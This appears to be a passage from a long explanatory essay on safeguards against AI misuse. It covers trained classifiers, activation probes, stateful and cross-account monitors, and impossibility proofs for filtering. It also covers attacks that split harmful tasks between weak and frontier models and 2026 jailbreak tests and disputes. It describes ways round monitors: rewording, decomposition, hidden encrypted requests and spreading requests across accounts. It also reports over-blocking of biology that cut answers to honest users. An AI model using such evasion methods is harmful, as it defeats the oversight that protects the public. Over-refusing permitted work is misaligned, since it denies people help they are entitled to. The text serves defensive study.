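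A smaller model trained as a filter can outperform a larger one prompted to reason. In the 2025 chemical-weapons test, Sharma and colleagues compared their trained classifiers with the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they prompted to act as a filter, with and without written reasoning. The classifiers blocked more attacks, refused fewer ordinary requests and cost less. Newer models reason much better, so a prompted filter might do better today, but reasoning about every message would still be slow and expensive.

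One way to reduce the computation is to do the reasoning in advance. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, had a language model divide long conversations with AI agents into short passages and judge each one by answering a series of questions about a written policy. When an answer was uncertain, the model moved to more specific questions or followed both possible answers. The researchers then used more than a million of the resulting labels to train a probe on Beam, a large model from their company, Reflection AI. The probe keeps a running memory of the conversation, so its score can depend on earlier messages as well as the current token.

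With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages. Kimi K3, which judged each passage once using a prompt based on the same policy, caught 72.7%. In one example, a user described destroying a company's records as routine offboarding work. The probe flagged the request, but Kimi K3 didn't, perhaps because the language was ordinary.

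The probe's advantage didn't extend to standalone cybersecurity questions, where all three language models that Alfano and colleagues tested did better than the probe at low false positive rates. At their stricter settings, Kimi K3 caught 58% of the harmful questions and flagged 0.1% of the harmless ones, while the probe caught 68% and flagged 2%. A chatbot that mostly receives single questions would benefit less from such a probe than a coding agent would.

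Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that an automated attacker had already used successfully against Beam. The success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56% when they counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the answer. But the probe missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested. The automated attacker had also had no chance to adapt to the probe, whereas an attacker with a rewriting model could keep trying new wordings against the live system.

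The 93.1% accuracy figure also excludes some of the hardest cases. When the labelling model's lines of reasoning led to different verdicts, the researchers left the passage unlabelled and excluded it from both training and scoring. Well-disguised requests are likely to produce such disagreement, so the probe's accuracy on them could be considerably lower.

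## Whether judging single messages can be enough

Better training can make a filter depend less on wording, but some researchers have tried to prove that no filter can fully succeed. Their proofs have little bearing on ordinary rewording. Others have shown a more serious problem, which is that a person can get dangerous help by sending only harmless messages.

### Programs and secret codes

A filter that judges code by its meaning has to work out what the code would do when run. Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that if some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can always determine correctly whether an arbitrary program has it. Computer scientists call such a question *undecidable*. Because people can send code to a chatbot and ask for code in return, Glukhov and colleagues conclude that filtering by meaning is undecidable in general.

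The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, so, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't strictly apply to real computers or to chatbots that handle texts of limited length. It also rules out only a filter that is right about every program. A real filter can block any program it fails to analyse, though it will then block some harmless ones too. But the theorem does point to a practical difficulty, since antivirus developers still struggle with programs written to avoid detection.

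Another of their arguments does apply to texts of limited length. Suppose the mystery chatbot is allowed to say "The weather was fine" but not "The gardener did it". A reader could tell the chatbot to use the first sentence as a code for the second. The same can be done with any permitted sentence and any forbidden one. A filter that receives only the answer, with no information about which codes the reader knows, therefore has to forbid everything or nothing.

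This proof assumes that the model can follow any code the user describes and that the filter never receives the description. An exchange classifier does receive it, because it reads the prompt along with the answer. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the proof doesn't cover such filters, but they expect undecidability to remain a problem.

The chatbot can answer the reunion question only because its wording and some general knowledge are enough to understand it. A filter with the same knowledge could understand it too, because a weak model that rewords a request in ordinary prose isn't using a secret code. Neither argument shows that a filter has to fail on such a question.

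### Puzzles that take too long to solve

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no efficient filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, which is quick to create but takes a long, predictable time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

In one such puzzle, the solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n. The answer is

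r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two secret primes, p and q. Cryptographers assume that someone who doesn't know the primes has to do the squarings one after another. The puzzle's creator knows them and can take a shortcut by calculating

e = 2^t mod (p − 1)(q − 1)

and then r^e mod n. With r = 2, t = 10 and n = 5 × 7 = 35, the solver needs ten squarings. The creator finds that e is 1,024 mod 24, or 16, and needs only four squarings to get from 2 to 2¹⁶. Both get the answer 16. In a realistic puzzle, the solver might need billions of steps and the creator a few thousand.

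The attacker in the proof encrypts a harmful request so that the puzzle's answer is the key. Language models normally use random numbers to choose between likely words. The attacker has a model write an innocent-looking prompt, but replaces the random numbers with the puzzle and the encrypted request. The target model recovers the numbers from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter with much less computing time can't solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

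The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist and that the filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to its internals. It also assumes a target model built to decode hidden requests, which Ball and colleagues concede "may exhibit contrived behavior". They prove related results for filters with more computing time, but those results require the model to share a secret key with the attacker or publish its own key.

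Current frontier models aren't known to search the word choices in a prompt for encrypted instructions. If a rewriting model hid instructions there, an ordinary chatbot would answer only the innocent prompt. The result therefore doesn't show that laundered prose can't be filtered. It also doesn't cover linear probes, which read the protected model's internal activity.

A weaker version of the problem exists in practice, because filters usually have to use less computation than the models they protect. A fast filter might miss a purpose that takes long reasoning to uncover. The reunion question takes only a step or two of reasoning. For harder cases, a provider can send suspicious requests to a slower, more capable judge, as Anthropic's staged system does.

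Ball and colleagues prove a result about output filters that holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. The result requires answers whose harmfulness is extremely hard to discover. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. Such answers are a reasonable concern with very capable models, but most laundered requests don't fit this description, because the user has to understand the answer to use it.

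### Permitted pieces

Glukhov and colleagues' argument about combining permitted answers applies more directly to ordinary prose, because nobody has to disguise anything. They write a forbidden text w as

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

where each e is a permitted piece and S is the structure that combines the pieces. If a user asks for each piece in a separate conversation, a filter that judges one message at a time sees neither the other pieces nor the structure.

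In the worst case, a chatbot limited to two answers can still reveal a secret. If a novel has 16 characters and the chatbot will answer only "yes" or "no", a reader can identify the murderer in four questions, because each answer can halve the list of suspects.

For a difficult technical project, the practical danger depends on whether a weak model can supply the structure, and no theorem settles this.

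### Tasks divided between two models

Jones and colleagues tested how well a safe frontier model and a weak one could carry out harmful tasks together. In one experiment, the goal was to produce a working program with a deliberate security flaw. The frontier model answered an ordinary programming question, and a weak model then altered the answer. In the most striking case, a pair of models completed 43% of 300 tasks, while neither model completed more than about 3% alone.

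Dividing the tasks doesn't by itself explain the result. When one model did both parts, the success rate was never above 17% for a weak model or 3% for a frontier model. The frontier models usually refused the harmful part, and most of the weak models wrote poor programs.

The misuse uplift from the strongest frontier model ranged from 4 to 41 percentage points across the five weak models, and how often a weak model succeeded alone was a poor guide to how much it gained. Two models that never succeeded alone gained only 4 and 10 points, perhaps because they couldn't edit the code reliably. The model that gained 41 points had succeeded 2% of the time alone. Of the two that already succeeded about a quarter of the time, one gained 25 points and the other only 6.

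The models were from 2023 and 2024. A language model wrote the tasks and another graded the results, and no security experts checked the programs. Errors in grading could change the exact rates, but they would have to be very one-sided to produce a jump from 3% to 43%.

The frontier model's provider saw only an ordinary programming question in each task. A monitor that checked the user's whole history might have found only a series of such questions. Checking the history can help only if some requests reveal part of the harmful purpose. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, found that training an open-weight model on harmless-looking answers from a safeguarded frontier model can make it better at harmful tasks.

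### Fifty hard biology questions

Brown and colleagues tested division on questions where a weak model needs help. They had a model generate thousands of biology questions and kept those that safety-trained models refused and weak models usually got wrong. They also required several strong models that were willing to answer to agree on an answer, which they treated as correct. Only 50 multiple-choice questions passed every check.

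They then compared asking directly with several jailbreaks and with having a weak model divide each question and combine the answers. These are the shares of questions answered correctly for some of the models:

| Strong model | Asked directly | Most successful jailbreak | Most successful division |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
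| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

GPT-5 resisted the jailbreaks much better than the other models did, and dividing the task had its greatest advantage over the jailbreaks on GPT-5. This fits the idea that division becomes more attractive as other methods stop working. But GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the parts, so its safety training still detected a problem in many of the others or made it cautious about the subject.

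The increase from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates the misuse uplift. Refusals counted as wrong answers, so when asked directly, GPT-5 scored far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The weak model scored about as well as guessing. Measured from 25%, the uplift was about 26 percentage points. The 50.6% is also uncertain because there were so few questions, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 37% to 64%.

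The results show that dividing up a problem can help with questions that weak models fail, but they don't show how many real projects resemble those questions. A laboratory project also requires more than correct multiple-choice answers.

Dividing biology questions that the strong model would have answered anyway gave worse results than asking them directly. Some information was probably lost when the weak model chose the parts or combined the answers. The method still helped with refused questions because a less accurate answer was more useful than a refusal.

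The guard model Llama Guard 3 8B had trouble recognising the parts. Its AUC on them was 0.60, only a little better than guessing, compared with 0.71 on jailbreak prompts. After the researchers trained it on a fifth of the examples, its AUC rose to 0.76 on the parts and 0.89 on the jailbreaks. This test favoured the defender, because the training and test examples came from the same attacks.

The test was also hard because the harmless examples were parts of biology questions that frontier models readily answer, so the guard couldn't succeed just by recognising a sensitive subject. It would be easier for a filter to distinguish the harmful parts from requests for recipes or holiday plans, but most of the false alarms would affect biologists.

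### Keeping the most suspicious requests

In the stateful monitor that Brown and colleagues propose, the trained guard scores every request. The monitor keeps up to 30 of each user's highest-scoring requests. When a new request arrives, a judge model reads the saved ones together, from most to least suspicious, and decides whether the user seems to be pursuing a harmful goal. If so, the system blocks the user's later requests.

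Suppose a reader asks the mystery chatbot 200 questions in a month, mostly about the setting and the author. In three of them, the reader asks who had a key to the greenhouse, who inherits the house and who has no alibi for Thursday. If the guard scores those three even slightly higher than the rest, they will appear together near the top of the judge's list. A simpler monitor that reads only the latest questions would no longer have those three in view once the reader had asked enough about other things.

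With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With the much smaller Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, even though the researchers had trained that model on the attacks. Collecting suspicious requests apparently helps little if the judge can't connect them.

The monitor also became less reliable when harmful users sent many harmless requests. Keeping only the most suspicious requests reduced this problem, but the false positive rate still rose considerably for every judge.

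Active honest users create a similar difficulty. Suppose a guard gives alarming scores to 1% of harmless requests, and its errors are independent. Someone who sends 10 requests has about a 10% chance of at least one such score:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096

Someone who sends 400 requests has about a 98% chance of getting at least one alarming score, and would get four on average. A judge looking at the saved requests therefore needs to consider how many the person sent in total. Even that wouldn't fully protect a toxicologist or a crime novelist, whose requests are likely to raise repeated alarms for the same innocent reason.

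### Following a sequence

Other monitors read a conversation in order instead of collecting its most suspicious parts. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested this approach on simulated conversations in which users give AI agents a task in stages. Their benchmark contains about 6,200 conversations, including some harmless ones for comparison and some in which the harmful instructions come from a website or email.

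For divided tasks, a monitor given only the agent's latest message had an AUC of 0.90, and one given the conversation so far had an AUC of 0.96. With a false positive rate of at most 10%, the first missed 22% of harmful conversations and the second missed 4%. Providers rarely accept a false positive rate as high as 10%, however.

The single-message monitor did far better here than Llama Guard did on the divided biology questions. One likely reason is that it judged what the agent was doing, not just what the user asked. In many conversations, the agent also did something openly harmful before the final step, whereas the requests in the biology test were all supposed to look harmless.

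A monitor can also flag a harmful conversation at the wrong time. Pramod and colleagues counted a warning as timely if it came after the agent had committed to something harmful but before it had carried out the overall goal. On divided tasks, the best monitor gave a timely first warning in only about half of the harmful conversations. Most of the other warnings came too early, often during preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

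Some monitors reacted to harmful language even when the agent was about to refuse. In conversations where the agent refused at the first harmful step, the monitors that judged its actions still raised an alarm 28% to 48% of the time with most models. These alarms differ from false alarms about innocent people, because the users had asked for something harmful. But stopping a conversation that was already safe would add work for human reviewers without preventing any harm.

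The benchmark also leaves out attackers who adapt to a monitor. One open-weight model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated their tools, so the conversations may be more uniform than real ones.

Giving a guard more context isn't always enough. *AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents that operate computers, reports that when tasks were divided into steps, no guard model flagged more than 5% of the first steps. When the guards read all the steps together, the best one flagged 27% of the tasks. Another guard, tested in three sizes, flagged between 15% and 17%. *AgentHazard* suggests that the guards' training limited them more than their size did. These guards saw only the instructions, whereas the monitors in the previous test could also see what the agent did.

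*PsychoPass* (2026) found that Llama Guard 4's performance fell to chance without the final turns of conversations in which someone gradually led a model towards harmful content. A monitor that tracked the direction of the conversation could find signs of manipulation within the first two or three turns. These signs may partly reflect how the attackers in the dataset tended to begin, so the monitor needs testing on ordinary conversations about sensitive subjects.

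A monitor also needs to distinguish sensitive conversations from harmful ones. *TRACE* (2026) uses a graded scale. One grade covers conversations about a sensitive subject with a credible harmless purpose. Another covers conversations that are moving in a harmful direction, but whose latest question could still get a harmless answer. A more serious grade applies when a natural answer to a disguised question would be harmful. A provider could respond differently to each grade, instead of treating every mention of poison as harmful.

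### Connecting several accounts

A history for each account is of limited use if one person has many accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that connects related requests from different accounts as they arrive. An ordinary monitor scores each request, and software groups the request with earlier ones of similar meaning. If a group becomes suspicious enough, a language model reads its most suspicious requests together and decides whether they are parts of one harmful project.

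The researchers tested the defense on cybersecurity tasks hidden among conversations with coding agents and other chatbots. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of the attacks and refused 1.47% of the harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false positive rate. The defense's advantage over the ordinary monitor was larger with ten harmless conversations per harmful one, and real traffic likely has far more than 100.

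A false positive rate of 1.47% is high for a public chatbot. It is about thirty times the share of traffic that Anthropic's final classifier system flagged, and it would mean about 400 refusals in 27,200 harmless conversations. The new monitor might work better for choosing cases to review than for refusing requests automatically. It adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic, because the language model runs only on the suspicious groups.

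A monitor that compares activity across sessions could detect rewording. During two months of testing one such monitor, people trying to get past it reused versions of the same jailbreak in different sessions and accounts. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often when there was more related activity in other sessions. Someone who uses a model to reword one question 50 times may likewise leave 50 related messages that a monitor can compare, even if each looks harmless alone.

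The grouping software still has to recognise that the parts of an attack are related. The testers found that changing the vocabulary could spread these parts across several groups, so the researchers had the monitor check neighbouring groups as well. A stateful monitor therefore still needs to separate meaning from wording. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, found that judging similar requests together cut the success rates of two known methods of repeated attack from 77% to 0% and from 80% to 9%, but attackers who adapted to the defence still succeeded.

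### Identity, stored data and honest users

A monitor that keeps a history for each user depends on users keeping the same accounts. Brown and colleagues argue that switching accounts takes an attacker time and money and may create unusual patterns. They suggest that providers could make switching harder by verifying identities or payments, much as banks have to check who their customers are.

Some evidence suggests that connecting requests works in practice. In 2025, Anthropic discovered a cyber espionage campaign whose operators had divided their work into requests that each seemed plausible on its own. The company combined evidence from different sessions and banned the accounts involved. The attackers had targeted about 30 organisations by then, so the case is better evidence that monitoring can stop a campaign than that it can prevent one.

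Identity checks would affect many people who have done nothing wrong. Some have no suitable documents, and others have good reasons to ask questions anonymously, for example about an illness or an abusive partner. Several people may also share a verified account. If a university department sends all its researchers' questions through one account, a monitor could mistake unrelated questions for parts of a single project.

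Storing requests also creates a conflict between detection and privacy. Keeping 30 requests per user takes little space, but those requests are likely to be among the most sensitive the person has sent. If the provider deletes them after a month, the monitor may miss a project that takes six months, but if it keeps them for years, a data breach could expose far more. A monitor that compares accounts also has to process the requests of people who have never done anything suspicious.

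Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and warn that high AUCs don't show that their monitors are ready to control real traffic. If misuse is rare, even a very accurate monitor can flag mostly innocent people. For example, if 100 of a provider's million users are planning serious harm, a monitor that flags 80% of them and 0.1% of everyone else would flag 80 harmful users and about 1,000 innocent ones.

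Wrongly banning a user can also do more damage than wrongly refusing a request, because a banned user may lose access to months of work, while a refused one can ask another question. A provider could reduce this harm by having a person review the evidence before a ban and letting users appeal. *PsychoPass* suggests a milder use of the score, in which a suspicious conversation makes the ordinary content filter more sensitive. An honest user might then get a few more refusals instead of losing the account, while someone with a harmful purpose would find it harder to make the next request look harmless.

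## How deployed safeguards held up in 2026

If the training view is right, a company can make its filters withstand varied attacks without blocking too many honest users. In 2026, outside testers attacked frontier models through the providers' own services. Those attacks test this prediction more directly than experiments on small open-weight guard models do.

### Four models under the same attacks

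In July, the nonprofit FAR.AI compared the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The team collected 67 techniques for getting past safeguards, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. Software chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500.

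The researchers used 360 harmful requests, 72 each on biology, chemistry, explosives, cybersecurity, and radiological and nuclear threats. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it drew specific, relevant harmful answers to at least 75% of the requests in any one domain. To save money, they first tried every attack on a few requests, then ran only the promising ones on the full set.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 attacks chosen by the tester | Average cost of finding one at random |
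|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

In the first round, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a medium reasoning setting and the other two models at a high one. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference put the two models whose safeguards held at a disadvantage.

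The costs of $58 and $278 are the total spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The whole random search therefore cost about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker who needs only one jailbreak would spend:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attacks tried before one works × attempts per attack

This estimate treats near-identical attacks as partly the same, because ten variations on one idea are harder to find than ten separate weaknesses. In four of the five domains, the estimated cost is $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. In biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for either model, it is over $14,200 for both. Only the simpler method puts Gemini's cost under $300. Both methods assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

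Where the search found no working attack, as in every domain for the two models whose safeguards blocked every attack tried, the researchers calculated a minimum average search cost. If none of n attacks chosen at random from the collection works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/n of the attacks in the collection would work. For 1,000 attacks, that is 0.3%, which the researchers converted into an average cost of at least $14,200. This figure applies only to random searches of the collection. A lucky attacker could pay less, and someone with a technique outside the collection might pay far less.

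"Held" also refers only to attacks written in advance. The researchers excluded methods that revise a prompt after seeing the model's response, although they say these can be particularly effective against the most robust models. Their automated judges also missed 24% of the harmful answers that people identified in a validation sample. If that rate applied to every attack, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to be scored at 75%, so some universal jailbreaks may have gone uncounted. But when people checked 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, they found no successful attacks.

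### Where the filters were

Timm and colleagues also sent the harmful requests without any disguise and recorded how often the provider's system blocked them before the model generated anything:

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | The other three domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81–100% | 81–94% | 0–20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97–100% | 0% | 0–3% |
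| Grok 4.5 | 81–83% | 0% | 0–39% |

Random search found universal jailbreaks for Gemini and Grok in every domain except biology, the only one in which both systems blocked most undisguised requests. This fits the training view, since each model resisted jailbreaking only where its company had apparently put a strong filter in front of it. The companies may also have given their models more refusal training on biology, so the filters might not fully explain the result. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaking in chemistry although its system blocked almost none of the undisguised chemistry requests in advance, so other layers can evidently prevent universal jailbreaks too.

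FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the $58 attack on Grok as working in every domain, but the technical report's result for biology contradicts this.

### A minimum standard

Alongside the comparison, FAR.AI proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A provider meets it by deploying reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered version of these attacks can reliably get usable help with the five kinds of harm. The standard relies on defences that developers have described publicly and already use in their products, so a company that fails it lags behind its peers. Passing it doesn't certify that a model is secure. FAR.AI plans to add attacks that adapt to the model in later versions.

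Timm and colleagues recommend combining text filters with monitors that read the model's reasoning and internal activity, because indirect phrasing can often get past text filters. Days after the launch, Barton-Cooper and FAR.AI's head, Gleave, wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that frontier safeguards "are not robust". They argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one.

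### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9. It shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 routed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and model distillation (training one model on another's outputs) to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

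The mystery publisher could do something similar by passing suspicious questions to an older chatbot that has read only the first half of the novel. An innocent reader would still get an answer, though a poorer one, and a reader trying to find out the ending would get only what the older chatbot knew. The handover likewise limits help with misuse to what Opus 4.8 can provide, as long as the classifier recognises the request. Anthropic reported in its system card that, because of the handover, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests.

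ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model* quotes Anthropic as saying that a bug bounty produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing, and that outside testing organisations found none either. If testers find jailbreaks at a steady rate, 1,000 hours without one is still compatible with a rate of one about every 330 hours. Attackers in Anthropic's earlier programme got complete sets of answers past the filters after an average of 27 hours, so even that rate would be a considerable improvement, although the two programmes may have used different criteria.

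Shortly after the launch, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed the safeguards using several AI agents. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the researcher published screenshots and described the answers as useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic replied that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of these outputs and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also said that persuading a model to continue despite its refusals exploits a known weakness but doesn't disable the separate classifiers.

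These accounts are partly compatible. Pliny may well have overcome Fable 5's refusal training, and Anthropic doesn't really deny this in its reply. Axios doesn't list psychological manipulation among the subjects the classifiers cover, so an answer about it wouldn't show that the classifiers had failed. Anthropic's point about other models matters in any test that uses several, because if a weak model writes the harmful part itself, the result doesn't show what the frontier model added. Outsiders can't settle the dispute from screenshots, because they would need to know which model wrote each answer and whether the information was hard to find elsewhere.

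### Why Anthropic withdrew it

On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* attributes the order to Pliny's claim. Anthropic's timeline instead points to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. *Fable's return and fallout* also links the order to the Amazon report.

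The government cited national security. Its concern was understandable, because someone had got past a safeguard within three days of the launch, and Anthropic describes the underlying model as better at hacking than all but the most skilled people. A method that finds ordinary vulnerabilities might also find extraordinary ones in a different program.

Anthropic argued that the method exposed no such abilities. When it tested less capable models, several found the same vulnerabilities, and all could write the same demonstration. In its view, the method had only got through requests that are probably harmless and that the classifiers block as a safety margin. It also says that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

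Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the negotiations, and the government then lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day.

The repair took less than three weeks, which supports the claim that companies can retrain filters quickly when they learn of a weakness. But the 99% figure covers only one technique and doesn't measure how well the new classifier would handle a version that a rewriting model had altered.

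### Rating a bypass

The dispute was harder to resolve because companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic then published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, developed with industry partners, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score four things:

- **Capability gain** is how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
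- **Breadth** is how many different offensive tasks it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the method into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the method.

The sum sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, the bypass is CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then would have given attackers something new, but every scanner now detects it, so the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today. The Amazon finding would probably also rate at or near the bottom of the scale if Anthropic's tests of other models are right.

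A rewriting model would mainly affect the last two scores. If it could disguise requests automatically, the user would need little skill, and if the method were public, anyone could obtain it. Capability gain would depend on the quality of the answers. The draft gives a lower score when many outputs are wrong and the user needs expertise to identify the correct ones, so a large jailbreak tax would make a bypass less severe.

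The scale covers only cybersecurity, and it rates bypasses, so it wouldn't apply to someone who divides a task into permitted requests.

### The cost of blocking biology

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology requests blocked. It had concluded that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they could not find elsewhere. Anthropic considered delaying the launch to refine the classifier, but this would have taken weeks or months.

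The safeguards also made Fable 5 much less useful to honest users. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the model scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 55.56% when testers counted refusals as failures. The safeguards therefore removed about two in five of its correct answers and dropped it from second place to 94th.

The retrained classifier of August 7 cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% and lets Fable 5 help with more questions about lab results, symptoms and clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, now Claude Opus 5, so professional researchers gained little. Anthropic plans to give them access through separate programmes for verified users.

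This is good evidence that retraining can greatly reduce false alarms, but weaker evidence that it can do so without missing more harmful requests. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but it doesn't give a miss rate. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in mid-July, so its biology result applies to the older classifier. A filter that blocks almost all biology is hard to fool by rewording, because the attacker has to hide the subject as well as the purpose. The August classifier has to separate harmful biology from the rest, which is harder. Repeating FAR.AI's test on it would measure how much robustness, if any, Anthropic gave up.

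### Newer comparisons

On December 1, Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of related harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to refusals. The index includes harmless requests because a model that refused everything would otherwise get the highest score, as Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains. It draws on four public evaluations and a new one that applies common adversarial techniques.

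The first version of Artificial Analysis's index covers only requests that have no legitimate use and involve harms nearly everyone condemns. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but it leaves out ambiguous requests, where rewording is likely to be most effective. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their companies' own services, and open-weight models without any separate classifiers. That is realistic for misuse, since anyone running an open-weight model can omit the classifiers, but a difference in scores between proprietary and open-weight models may reflect the classifiers rather than the models.

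Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds against newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra failed in 1.4% of attempts involving chemical weapons and 2.9% of those involving biological weapons. The figures for Gemini 4 Neon were 5.7% and 6.2%. A single success is much easier to achieve than the universal jailbreak FAR.AI tested for, so these figures don't contradict the finding that some models' safeguards held up.

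Success also depends heavily on the attacker. In a public competition that Gray Swan ran in November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded at least once, and they averaged 133 successes each. The average success rate per attempt is therefore a poor guide to what a skilled and persistent person can do.

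### Attackers who adapt

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied the kind of attack that FAR.AI left out. In February 2026, it announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This is a strong reason not to assume that safeguards that stop prewritten attacks are secure in general, though it predates Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and so doesn't show that either would fail. In November, AISI warned in a case study that the way evaluators select attacks can make a monitor look more reliable than it is.

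The institute also found encouraging evidence. Davies reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that testers had broken every system they tried, but that for some models the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. More capable models were hardly more resistant, with capability accounting for about 10% of the variation in resistance. The improvement therefore seems to have come from work on safeguards, as the training view would predict.

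### The closest test of a weak rewriting model

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a weak rewriting model. FAR.AI's rules would allow a model to reword a request once without seeing the response, but its results don't report such attacks separately. FAR.AI also removed technical requests that simple rephrasing could make harmless, which excluded some of those most suited to laundering.

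Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, came closer. An uncensored open-weight model reworded each of 7,826 harmful requests once to make it more persuasive, with no feedback from the target. In a separate test, it could keep revising its prompts in response to the target's answers. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models from different companies considered the answer harmful:

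| Target | One persuasive rewording | Repeated revision with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.00% | 8.52% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.42% | 5.02% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.63% | 8.75% |

All these rates are far below the 79% to 88% that Golchin and Wetter found after a single rewording. The newer models may be more robust, but the results aren't directly comparable, because the judging was stricter and adding persuasion is different from removing alarming words. Rewording still succeeded much more often than fixed disguises such as codes, which worked in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5.

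Franco had switched to a newer rewriting model by the time of the Fable 5.1 test, so part of the higher rate could be due to better rewriting rather than weaker safeguards. If better rewriting explained the whole increase, repeated revision might be expected to have improved about as much as a single rewording. But among prompts that the target answered, the success rate rose from 0.7% to 9.5% for a single rewording and only from 9.7% to 12.1% for repeated revision. Fable 5.1 was therefore probably more susceptible to persuasion, though confirming this would require testing both targets with the same rewriting model.

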